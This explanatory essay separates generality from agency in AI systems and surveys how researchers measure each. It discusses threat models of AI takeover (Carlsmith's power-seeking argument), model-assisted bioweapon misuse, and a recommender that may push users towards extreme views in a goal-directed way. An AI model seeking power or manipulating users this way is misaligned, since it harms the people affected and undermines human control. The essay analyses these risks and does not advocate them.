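# Generality and agency as separate dimensions of AI risk

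## The difference between breadth of skill and pursuit of goals

An AI system is general if it does many kinds of task well, and narrow if it does only a few. Its agency is the extent to which it pursues goals by acting on the world. Engineers have built many systems that have generality or agency but not both. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe rely on both properties, and people on every side of the debate sometimes talk as if a system with one must have the other, or soon will.

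ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot model that OpenAI released in 2022, could translate a letter, explain a tax rule or write a short program. After each answer, it did nothing until someone typed again. DeepMind's program AlphaGo only plays the board game Go. It learned from professionals' games and from games against itself, and in each position it looks for the move that makes a win most likely. If the opponent blocks one route to victory, it looks for another. AlphaGo therefore pursues a goal more persistently than the chat model did, despite having a far narrower range of skills.

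This account is simplified. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades both systems on four scales from 0 to 5, and AlphaGo leads only on autonomy (acting without outside direction), by 3 to 2. The chat model leads on generality by 3 to 1, as expected. It also leads by 2 to 1 on efficacy, which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, because its words can influence people while AlphaGo's moves affect only the game. On goal complexity it leads by 3 to 2 because it can handle complicated requests.

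This weakens the case for calling AlphaGo the agent of the pair, though less than it seems to. When a person types a complicated request, the goal is the person's, and answering it well does not show that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. The case for AlphaGo rests on goal-directedness, the tendency of a system to use its abilities towards a goal, and none of the four scales quite measures that. Agency covers several properties, and a system can have some without the others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also count generality as part of agency, so under their scheme a broader system is more of an agent simply because it is broader. This suits their purpose of sorting AI agents for regulators, but it obscures the difference between generality and agency.

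Crossing them gives four cells:

| | Agent | Not an agent |
|---|---|---|
| General | ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer to finish a task | ChatGPT-3.5 without tools, which answers questions on any subject |
| Narrow | AlphaGo, which plays Go to win | A spam filter, which sorts e-mail |

The lines between the cells are blurry because both properties come in degrees. A self-driving Waymo car sits between AlphaGo and a chat model in breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it 2 for generality, because driving is a bundle of related tasks, and 4 for autonomy, the highest grade among the four systems they profile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists AlphaFold 3 as a general-purpose system because models of this sort adapt to a variety of tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small ring-shaped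 ones. Most people would call AlphaFold 3 narrow, since it predicts the structures of biological molecules and cannot hold a conversation. Both descriptions are defensible, so anyone whose argument depends on the word "general" should specify which meaning they intend.

A system can also change cells while its underlying model stays the same. A scaffold is ordinary software that runs a model repeatedly, gives it tools and feeds it results. It can turn a model that answers questions into a system that takes actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore apply their grades to a particular deployment and expect them to change when developers add tools or memory.

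### The simplest account of takeover

The grid is best known for its use in thinking about takeover, a catastrophe in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity in pursuit of goals that people did not intend. On the simplest account, which was circulating among AI safety researchers by 2023, takeover requires both general knowledge and a fairly strong form of agency. To have general knowledge, the system must be trained on something that covers much of the real world, such as the text of the internet, rather than something as narrow as a board game. To have the necessary agency, it must steer the world towards particular states over long periods, rather than only predict what is likely to come next. A possible third condition is some direct way to act, because even a system that met the first two would struggle to take over if it could only make moves in a chess game.

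On this account, neither breadth of skill nor pursuit of goals is enough on its own for an AI takeover. Game-playing programs had for years pursued winning far better than any human, but nobody had reason to fear them because their skills were so narrow. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, knew more than most people about most subjects and reasoned fluently, yet it seemed to have few goals of its own and few means of acting on any. The two properties looked independent in practice, which surprised those who had expected broad intelligence to come with goals. If strong agents are safe so long as they stay narrow, researchers can test ways to control them in small, closed domains before anyone builds a general one.

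This describes the systems of 2023 well, but the examples don't support a word as strong as "independent". A broad model without goals and a goal-seeking program without breadth show that the two properties can exist separately. They are weak evidence about whether the properties will stay separate once companies have a reason to combine them. GPT-4's place in the grid no longer represents leading models, which now act as agents. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's claims that GPT-6 Astra can fill out forms and move across web pages. By November, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026), users could connect one of the company's always-on assistants to several of their own computers.

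The simple account also covers only takeover and sets aside misuse, in which a person supplies the goal and an AI system supplies the skill. A model that follows instructions could design a lethal virus for someone who asks. It would need no goal of its own to do this, and making it more obedient would not help.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction qualifies, but so might a future in which people survive and never again have a say in what happens. One premise of Carlsmith's argument is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. A separate premise, which a reader can reject, is that this would be an existential catastrophe. He assumes only that we want to avoid losing power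 to systems we no longer control, not that humans should always keep it.

"Catastrophe" is a much broader term than "existential catastrophe" and has no agreed threshold. It covers harm on the scale of a whole society or beyond, such as mass death or economic ruin, whether or not humanity later recovers. Carlsmith gives more than a trillion dollars of damage, in 2021 dollars, as an example of high impact, which can serve as a rough floor. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe by any standard, but humanity's long-term potential might well survive it. Showing that an AI system could cause such a pandemic therefore does not show that it could cause an existential catastrophe.

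*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects several of the many schemes for classifying possible AI catastrophes. One lists malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AIs; another lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks; a third splits existential risks into decisive ones, which strike at once, and accumulative ones, which build up. The survey reasonably finds these divisions fairly subjective. Four kinds are enough to examine what the AI itself must be like for each catastrophe to happen. In a takeover, AI systems gain power for ends that nobody intended. In misuse, people use an AI system's skill for their own ends. In a gradual loss of human influence, people hand over more and more work and decisions until human choices no longer steer the economy or the state, without any system having seized power. In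 harm through narrow systems, an AI that is good at one dangerous thing, or that runs one vital service, does enormous damage despite being useless at nearly everything else.

The categories of misuse and harm through a narrow system overlap. A terrorist's use of a specialised biology model belongs to both, because "misuse" refers to where the goal came from and "narrow" refers to what the system can do.

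### Why the distinction matters

Suppose that every route to an AI catastrophe ran through a general agent of some demanding kind. Write $C$ for a catastrophe by a certain date and $G$ for the existence of such an agent by that date. Then

$$P(C) \le P(G),$$

and anyone who gives such agents a 5% chance by 2040 can give catastrophe by 2040 no more than 5%. Doubt about general agents would be real reassurance. If some routes need less, the sum has a second part:

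$$P(C) = P(C \text{ and } G) + P(C \text{ and not } G).$$

Doubt about $G$ lowers the first term but does not usefully limit the second. A sceptic about general agents therefore has to assess each remaining route separately, and may still find them all unlikely for other reasons.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* describes how many people tune out of the whole discussion because they assume catastrophic risk requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that could do almost everything humans can. Its main counterexample is an expert with bad intentions, who needs only a model with powerful biological skills to develop a new bioweapon. The article also points out that models so far have been far above human level at some things and well below it at others. If progress stays this uneven, the first society-scale dangers should come from systems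 that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

The article concedes that loss of control depends on AGI, which may concede too much. The systems in Carlsmith's argument have to outperform the best humans only on some set of tasks that brings significant power today. His examples include scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. The systems also have to plan and to understand what power would do for them. These requirements are demanding, but they fall well short of "almost everything humans can do", and someone who doubts that AGI is near might still think such a system is. How broad a system must be to pose a danger is therefore open to dispute even for takeover, where the case for needing breadth is strongest.

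The same mistake is possible with agency. If a chatbot only answers questions, that is a fair reason to doubt that it will seize power, but a poor reason to doubt that it will teach someone to make a weapon. Developers appear to recognise that the information a model provides can be dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several of them added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

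### Five heads for comparing the arguments

Two properties are too coarse for the comparison, since "agency" covers several things and a system can be broad without being especially good at anything. What a catastrophe argument needs of the AI itself, its requirement profile, falls under five heads:

- Breadth: how many different kinds of task must the system do well?
- Capability: how well must it do them? AlphaGo has very little breadth and superhuman capability.
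- Goals: must the system itself tend to use its abilities towards some end, or can a person supply the end?
- Autonomy: how far must it act without a human directing or approving each step?
- Affordances: which actions must be open to it, such as running code, sending messages or moving money?

Autonomy and affordances are easy to confuse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare an AI adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions. The two might reason equally well and differ only in their affordances. The bank could still limit the second system's autonomy by requiring a human signature on every trade.

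The headings cover only what an argument needs, not everything that would make the risk worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports growing concern that powerful AI agents are a risk factor for acute misuse as well as for loss of control. That seems right, since a criminal can do more with a tireless agent than with a chatbot, but it doesn't show that misuse requires an agent.

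The virus designer example shows how a profile works. The argument requires little breadth, since biology may be enough, but great capability within that field. The AI needs no goals, hardly any autonomy, and no affordance beyond showing text to a user. The person must want the deaths, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. An argument that requires little of the AI usually requires a lot of someone else, and that is likely to be its weak point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is hard to judge how much material barriers still hold such people back.

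## What makes an AI system general

People call a system general because it does many kinds of task well, because it learned from broad data, or because it can learn new kinds of task. A system can have one of these properties without the others. Breadth looks like the easiest of the five criteria to check, but counting the kinds of task a system does well would measure only the first property.

Broad training data, competence at many tasks and the ability to learn new tasks do not always occur together. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had learned from millions of web pages on all sorts of subjects but did very few tasks well. An engineer could put a hundred specialised programs behind one menu, and the bundle would do a hundred kinds of task without having learned from broad data, but it would never learn a new one. A newborn child can learn nearly anything, though it can do almost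 nothing yet.

Some researchers treat the ability to learn as the property that matters. According to Turing Post, a paper that the AI researcher Yann LeCun co-authored in early 2026 proposes "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a goal. Such a system could adapt until it beat humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. Current language models may be much broader than they are adaptable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether models improved with practice at the complicated board game *Earthborne Rangers*. Each model had eight practice playthroughs and then two scored ones, of which the testers kept the better score. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence that the models learned from experience. The test covered only one game and the models of mid-2026,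 and developers can still teach a model new skills by training it further. But the result suggests that a model can be very broad and still depend on its developer to become broader.

The range of tasks a system does well now is the best place to start when judging risk, because it limits the harm the system could do now. Broad training matters mainly because it produces that range. The ability to learn matters when an argument for catastrophe depends on the system learning a skill that nobody taught it, an extra requirement that is easy to overlook.

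All three differ from capability, which AlphaGo has in only one game. But counting the tasks a system does well requires first deciding what level of performance counts as "well", so breadth and capability are harder to separate in measurement than in definition.

### Success plotted against difficulty

Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, proposed a way to measure both capability and generality from the same set of results. They assign each task in a pool a difficulty, then plot the share of tasks the system solves at each level of difficulty. This plot is called an "agent characteristic curve", an idea that comes from the statistics of psychological testing. The system's capability is the area under the curve, and its generality is how steeply the curve falls.

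The area under the curve has an advantage over an average score because adding impossible tasks to the pool doesn't change the area. The curve is already at zero for tasks that hard. Adding a thousand of them would pull the average towards zero, although the system hasn't changed.

The link between steepness and generality is less obvious, and an example helps. Suppose a reliable system solves every task up to difficulty 3 and none beyond, while a patchy system solves half of all tasks up to difficulty 6 and none beyond. The areas are

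$$1 \times 3 = 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times 6 = 3,$$

so the two are equally capable. The reliable system is the more general, because nothing below its limit defeats it. The patchy system goes further in some places and fails at easy tasks in others.

Both of these curves end in a vertical drop, so slope alone can't separate them and the measure needs a stand-in for steepness. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, use the spread of the system's successes over the range of difficulty. Write $\psi(h)$ for the share of tasks that the system solves at difficulty $h$, and $\bar h$ for the average difficulty of its successes. Then

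$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S},$$

where $\Gamma$ is generality. The reliable system has $\bar h = 1.5$ and $S = 1.5$, which gives a generality of 0.67. The patchy one has $\bar h = 3$ and $S = 3$, which gives 0.33.

The formula agrees with intuition in this case, but it can also give a more capable system a lower generality score. A strong system that solves every task up to difficulty 6 has a spread of $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.24, and a generality of 0.24. That is lower than the patchy system's score, even though the strong system solves all the same tasks and as many again. Burden and Hernández-Orallo avoid this problem by noting that one usually compares systems with a similar area under the curve. Dhar and colleagues call $\Gamma$ a direct measure of generality, which overstates what it measures. They also use "generality" for a system's average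 performance over all tasks, which is closer to capability.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate generality with a grid in which an agent has a limited number of steps to reach a goal square. The difficulty of a layout is one minus the probability that an agent moving at random reaches the goal in time. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable. An agent that trained on grids where the goal was usually in the upper half, and now finds it only there, is specialised.

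They expect risk to rise with generality on the whole, because it takes longer to establish that a system is safe when it can do more kinds of task. But they also find generality somewhat reassuring, since users can tell roughly where an assistant's limits are if it handles every easy task, but not if it handles only some of them.

By the paper's own account, its measure does not capture performance across very different areas, which is a serious limit for assessing catastrophic risk. A system that can do half of all tasks might do every task in biology and none in law, or it might have a 50% chance of doing any given task, and the two curves would be identical. The difference matters a great deal for biosecurity. The method also needs a single scale of difficulty for the whole pool of tasks. A random walker provides one for tasks inside a grid, but there is no obvious equivalent for comparing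 writing a sonnet with preparing a tax return.

### Counting domains

The other approach is to list kinds of task and count how many a system covers. Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI* (2023), as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise it, defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. It classes systems as narrow or general, then grades their performance against skilled adults. "Competent" means the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. AlphaGo ranks as a narrow Virtuoso. The leading chatbots of around 2024 ranked as general but only "Emerging", about level with an unskilled person. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and be able to learn new skills, so this definition combines two of the meanings of "general".

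Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think a yes-or-no division is too crude and grade generality itself:

| Level | What the system can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No task in any domain | None |
| 1 | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| 2 | A set of closely related tasks with a common structure | Waymo car |
| 3 | Several domains that call on different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
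| 4 | Most human cognitive domains | None |
| 5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

Each level of the scale covers a wide range of systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, was much better than ChatGPT-3.5 at most things and could operate a computer, but both are rated 3. That is defensible if the scale is supposed to ignore capability, but the lower levels require "mastery", so the scale does partly measure capability.

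The number of fields an AI system covers depends on how much skill is required for a field to count. A model that performs at the 60th percentile of skilled adults in nine fields and at the 95th in a tenth covers ten fields by the Competent standard but only one by the Expert standard. Anyone arguing that an AI could take over by combining expert skill in several fields needs to use the Expert count, not the larger Competent one.

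The count also depends on how one divides tasks into domains, since board games could be one domain or several hundred. Both scales use human abilities as the reference, which is reasonable for forecasting effects on jobs but fits less well when a system specialises in something no human does.

### Do skills rise together?

If a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at everything, the choice of list matters less, and a handful of tests will show how broad a model is. Psychologists asked whether people's abilities go together in this way, and their work gave "general" another meaning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities rather than the number of them.

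The usual tool is factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the pattern in a table of test scores. For language models, one factor often accounts for most of the pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on twelve tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the average correlation between those tests was 0.73 and that a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied the same method to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

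Other researchers have found more than one factor. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three in data from 29 models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight in data from 60. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, observes that the number depends as much on the rule for deciding which factors to keep as on the data. The number also depends on the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* takes these conflicting results as a sign that the studies don't meet the conditions for this sort of analysis, which include having tests broad enough to cover the relevant abilities.

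The single large factor that some studies find could arise because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, arithmetic and sprinting scores will correlate strongly in a group of children aged six to fourteen, because older children are better at both. When Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's size would predict, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. This suggests that the explanation accounts for only part of the correlation.

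Zhu made a similar adjustment using release dates, since companies now seldom publish the size of their models. His data came from a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot covering 421 model configurations (a configuration is one model at one effort setting) and twelve benchmarks. The main results rest on the 96 configurations that had a score on every benchmark. The largest factor held 74.5% of the variation that the tests had in common, and its share fell to 59.6% after he adjusted for release date. With so few configurations, the size of that fall is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. Zhu also cautions that later models are better, so the adjustment removes real progress along with everything else that changes over time.

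Four of Zhu's benchmarks stand in for paid professional work or for jobs that take many steps and several tools. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, even though working through a long job seems different from answering exam questions. Among current models, then, skill at agentic work seems to rise along with skill at everything else. These benchmarks measure how well models do work that someone assigns them, so the result doesn't show whether the models have goals.

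He then hid each of the four in turn and tried to predict its scores from the remaining eleven. A single overall index explained about 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a three-factor description explained about 81%. The three-factor description did better with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. One number captures most of the differences between these models but probably misses some further structure.

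### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to boil everything down to one number is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which drew on 39 benchmarks when Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* discussed it. Older tests become too easy and newer ones have no scores for old models, so Epoch AI estimates a capability $C_m$ for each model $m$ and a difficulty $D_b$ for each benchmark $b$ on a common scale. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out, the core of the method is a logistic curve,

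$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

in which $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores on that benchmark climb. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The best score available has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The formula resembles Burden and Hernández-Orallo's curves, but they let each system have its own steepness and used that as their measure of generality. In the index, the steepness $\alpha_b$ belongs to the benchmark, and the model's only parameter is $C_m$. Two models with the same index could therefore differ greatly in how even their abilities are across tasks, and the difference would show up only as a poor fit between predicted and actual scores. The index is based on the assumption that one broad capability lies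 behind the scores. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low number despite being very good in its own field.

The assumption has decent support for ordinary language models. In Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. As with the sprinting children, a wide spread of release dates raises such correlations, which Epoch AI acknowledges.

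Epoch AI looked for patterns in benchmark scores beyond general capability and found one, which was only borderline significant. Models that ranked high on it were good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and maths, and the top five were all Claude models from Anthropic. This is thin evidence, but it bears on why the scores move together. There may be a single underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" possibility. Under the "contingent" possibility, the abilities are separate and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

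Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at maths as a result. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be odd if one improvement raised every skill. Later results are consistent with the contingent view but don't settle the matter. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude were especially strong at software, but that the weakness in maths had shrunk to within a point of the general index in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If the contingent view is right, developers can choose which skills go together, and someone could build a model with a single dangerous skill. On the deep view, a model that is superb at biology will tend to be superb at much else, whether or not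 anyone wanted that.

### How uneven models remain

A model's skills can be very unequal even when those skills are correlated across models. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in maths, and 10, 20 and 30 in writing. The correlation is perfect and factor analysis would find exactly one factor, but all three models write badly. These studies compare models, so they cannot detect a weakness that every model shares. Epoch AI's separate scores for maths and software have the same limit, because they reflect how hard tasks are for AI systems rather than for people.

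The choice of benchmarks probably also hides some unevenness. The index needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out leaderboards on which people vote for the better of two results. Dhar and colleagues found that models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, poorly predicted which models people preferred in such votes. An index without these votes therefore measures little of the qualities that only people can judge.

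In late 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported a stream of new mathematical proofs from AI systems in *AI #196*, and in the same issue called the systems "remarkably bad" at writing. In the next issue, *AI #197*, thezvi judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent and, in many ways, less useful. This is one experienced user's opinion, but it describes the kind of gap a single index would miss.

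### Three hard cases

AlphaZero, the program that DeepMind built after AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from the rules. Each training run produced a player of one game, so the chess player can't play Go. People often call AlphaZero general because it used the same learning method each time. That method is fairly general, but each player is narrow. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, each player belongs at level 1 with AlphaGo, and only the collection of players has a claim to level 2. A player's curve also depends on the pool of tasks. If the pool contains only chess positions, the chess player looks both capable and general. If it also contains an equal number of Go positions at every difficulty, the chess player's curve drops to half the height. The risk from a given system depends on what the player can do, while the method matters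 more for what people could build next, because it lets them produce a new specialist without inventing a new approach.

AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, is general by some definitions and narrow by others. It learned from biological data alone and produces one kind of answer, so its training and its range of skills are both narrow. If it were tested only on proteins, it could still look very general. Researchers also use its predictions for many purposes, which is roughly why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could list AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. But a tool can have many uses and still do only one thing, as a microscope does. A regulator can judge from breadth of use how far a system's effects may spread, but not whether the system could plan a campaign or talk its way past a guard.

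The last case is a language model that is excellent at code and weak elsewhere, a much more lopsided version of the Claude pattern. Its training was probably broad, since developers usually make such models from general ones. It counts as broad if the bar is low and narrow if the bar is at expert level, and the Epoch index would give it a middling score that reflects neither its strength in code nor its weakness elsewhere. Code is an unusual speciality because so many other tasks can be done by writing programs. A model that plays chess badly may still be able to write a program that plays it well, and a count of the tasks the model does well unaided would leave that out.

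## What makes an AI system an agent

Agency concerns what a system does with its abilities, while breadth and capability describe what it can do. For example, a language model that could write a strong chess program won't write one until somebody asks. The four parts of agency are goal-directedness, planning, autonomy and affordances, and a system can have some without the others.

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to get her from London to Lisbon by Friday for under £300. A strongly goal-directed assistant keeps searching after the first ten fares turn out to be too expensive. Planning means working out a sequence of steps before taking them, and by doing so the assistant might discover that the cheapest flight lands after the last train into town. Its autonomy is how much it does without her approval. Its affordances are the actions available to it, which might include searching for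 fares but not paying for them.

A user can quickly change two of the properties that make an AI assistant an agent, by giving it a card number or by telling it to stop checking with them. The assistant's goal-directedness and planning depend far more on the model and how the developer trained it.

### Two ways to divide agency

Researchers break agency into different components, and the choice affects whether breadth counts as one of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from the one for self-driving cars. At level 1, a system automates a single task. At level 2, it automates several, but a person must stay ready to take over at any moment. At level 3, it does most things alone and relies on a person for critical decisions. A level 4 system does everything alone in certain circumstances, and a level 5 system needs no oversight. They argue that nobody should want level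 5 unless the system is well aligned, has limited abilities and can't affect anything outside a contained space.

They grade efficacy on a grid that combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, mediated or physical. In a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people who act on what it tells them. A system with limited powers in a physical environment scores 3, as does one with moderate powers in a mediated environment. Efficacy therefore combines a system's affordances with its skill and with how much is at stake.

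Goal complexity is mostly a measure of planning. At the low end, a system pursues a single goal directly. Further up, it breaks goals into subgoals, and at the top it can generate its own goals without limit. One suggested way to estimate goal complexity roughly is by how long people need for the tasks that the system can complete. Level 0 is for things that pursue no goal and so aren't agents, but the scale includes no test for identifying them.

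Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three "pillars": affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Their example of missing affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes the two. Intelligence covers learning, knowledge and reasoning, and they count planning as a kind of reasoning.

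| Property | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Taken for granted above level 0 of goal complexity | A pillar |
| Planning | Goal complexity | Part of intelligence |
| Autonomy | A scale | No pillar of its own |
| Affordances | Part of efficacy | A pillar |
| Breadth | A scale, called generality | Part of intelligence |

Both schemes include breadth as part of agency, so neither fully separates generality from agency. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, a system that learns more about the world becomes more of an agent even if its goals and powers stay the same. They acknowledge this, and list training a system on one narrow task as a way to restrict its agency. The claim that narrow systems are less agentic is therefore true by definition, so it can't be used as evidence about whether broad systems tend to pursue goals.

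Their definition suits their purpose, which is to find an ingredient of dangerous AI that developers could leave out. It also allows for a highly intelligent system with no goals, which they propose to build. So the overlap is in the word "agency", not in the pillars, and anyone can avoid it by naming the pillar they mean.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing among them, planning, learning from feedback, and autonomy, which they define as exercising the other six without outside control. The list doesn't include breadth. A motion-sensitive light switch has a fixed response to a stimulus and very little agency. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle, so Chai and Railton count it as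 a modest agent. They say the same of a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up.

Chai and Railton nonetheless think that agency and intelligence grow together, because acting produces feedback to learn from. They cite AlphaZero, whose play improved as its developers removed human input and let it learn from its own games. This is good evidence that acting can increase capability, but much weaker evidence that it broadens capability, since each AlphaZero player learned only one game.

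### Whether a system has a goal at all

Goal-directedness is the hardest of the four parts to establish. Observers can usually see a system's affordances and autonomy in how people have set it up, but they have to infer its goals.

Bengio and colleagues infer whether a system has a goal partly from how it was trained. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures has none if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, because the evidence then determines every answer. If its engineers gave one category twice the weight of another, it would have a preference. By this standard, a spam filter has a preference if its makers decided that blocking a real email is twice as bad as letting an advert through. Hardly anyone would call that filter an agent, so having a preference in this sense must be a much weaker property than pursuing a goal.

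On this view, a language model that has only learned to continue human text has no goal, since it reproduces whatever people would probably write next. Developers usually then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which makes it goal-directed. Even without this further training, the model can serve a goal if the software around it writes that goal into its input, because it then continues the text as someone with that goal might.

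The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for agency that doesn't depend on how a system came about. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) applies Dennett's "intentional stance" to AI: a system is an agent to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals. This description is very useful for AlphaGo. Its opponent can't calculate what its network will do, but can predict that it will defend a large group of threatened stones, because it would lose the game without them. Describing a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees adds nothing, because "it switches the heater on below 20 degrees" predicts the same behavior.

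The intentional stance is attractive mainly because it avoids a dispute about whether machines have minds. Its weakness is that its usefulness depends on who is predicting. Someone who had never seen a thermostat's wiring might find it quite helpful to talk about what the thermostat wants. A separate problem is that irrelevant features of a prompt may change a language model's behaviour, as Ward notes, which would make a goal a poor guide to what the model will do.

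Ward adds that an agent should adapt robustly across a range of general environments to achieve coherent goals, and treats this as essentially the same condition as usefulness. The two conditions seem to differ, because describing AlphaGo as trying to win is extremely useful even though it can operate in only one environment. The added condition makes breadth part of agency again.

### What would happen if actions had different effects

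A causal test relies less on the observer. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change how they behave if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. The paper's contrasting example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, which would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

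Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The chance of getting the cheese is therefore

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

if the mouse goes right, and

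$$0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.30$$

if it goes left. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, these figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn of the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips to the opposite side. The mouse adapts to what its choices do, which makes it an agent.

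The same method can reveal what the agent wants. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of cheese the same wherever it ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned this into a procedure for identifying decisions and goals from experiments, and proved that it gives correct answers under certain assumptions, including that an agent always makes the best available choice given what it knows. No real system does that, so the proof doesn't guarantee the right answer for an actual AI.

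The causal test can still find a goal that designers overlooked. Some researchers worry that a system recommending videos or articles might push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. An earlier proposal was meant to remove any incentive to change users' minds by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks the user makes. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers would probably build the user model from past clicks. If people had reacted differently to recommended content, the model would have predicted different clicks, and the recommender would have learned to choose different content. By the causal test, the recommender may therefore still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. A system can evidently pass this test without much breadth or any ability to hold a conversation.

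The test gives an awkward result for systems that no longer learn. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on as the room gets colder, so the thermostat alone fails the test. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour. The finished system is fixed, so it fails alone, but it passes together with its training process, which would have produced different behaviour in a different world.

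Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents do get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. It's less satisfying for judging risk, because people deploy the finished system. A better question for that purpose is whether the finished system changes its behaviour when it gets new information about what its actions do. A thermostat can't take in such information, but language models often can. If a model's instructions mention that two buttons have swapped functions, for example, it can press the other one without any new training.

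### From the thermostat to a model in a loop

A thermostat has considerable autonomy, since it runs for years without anyone approving its decisions. But it has only one affordance, cannot plan, and has a goal only if its designers count as part of the system.

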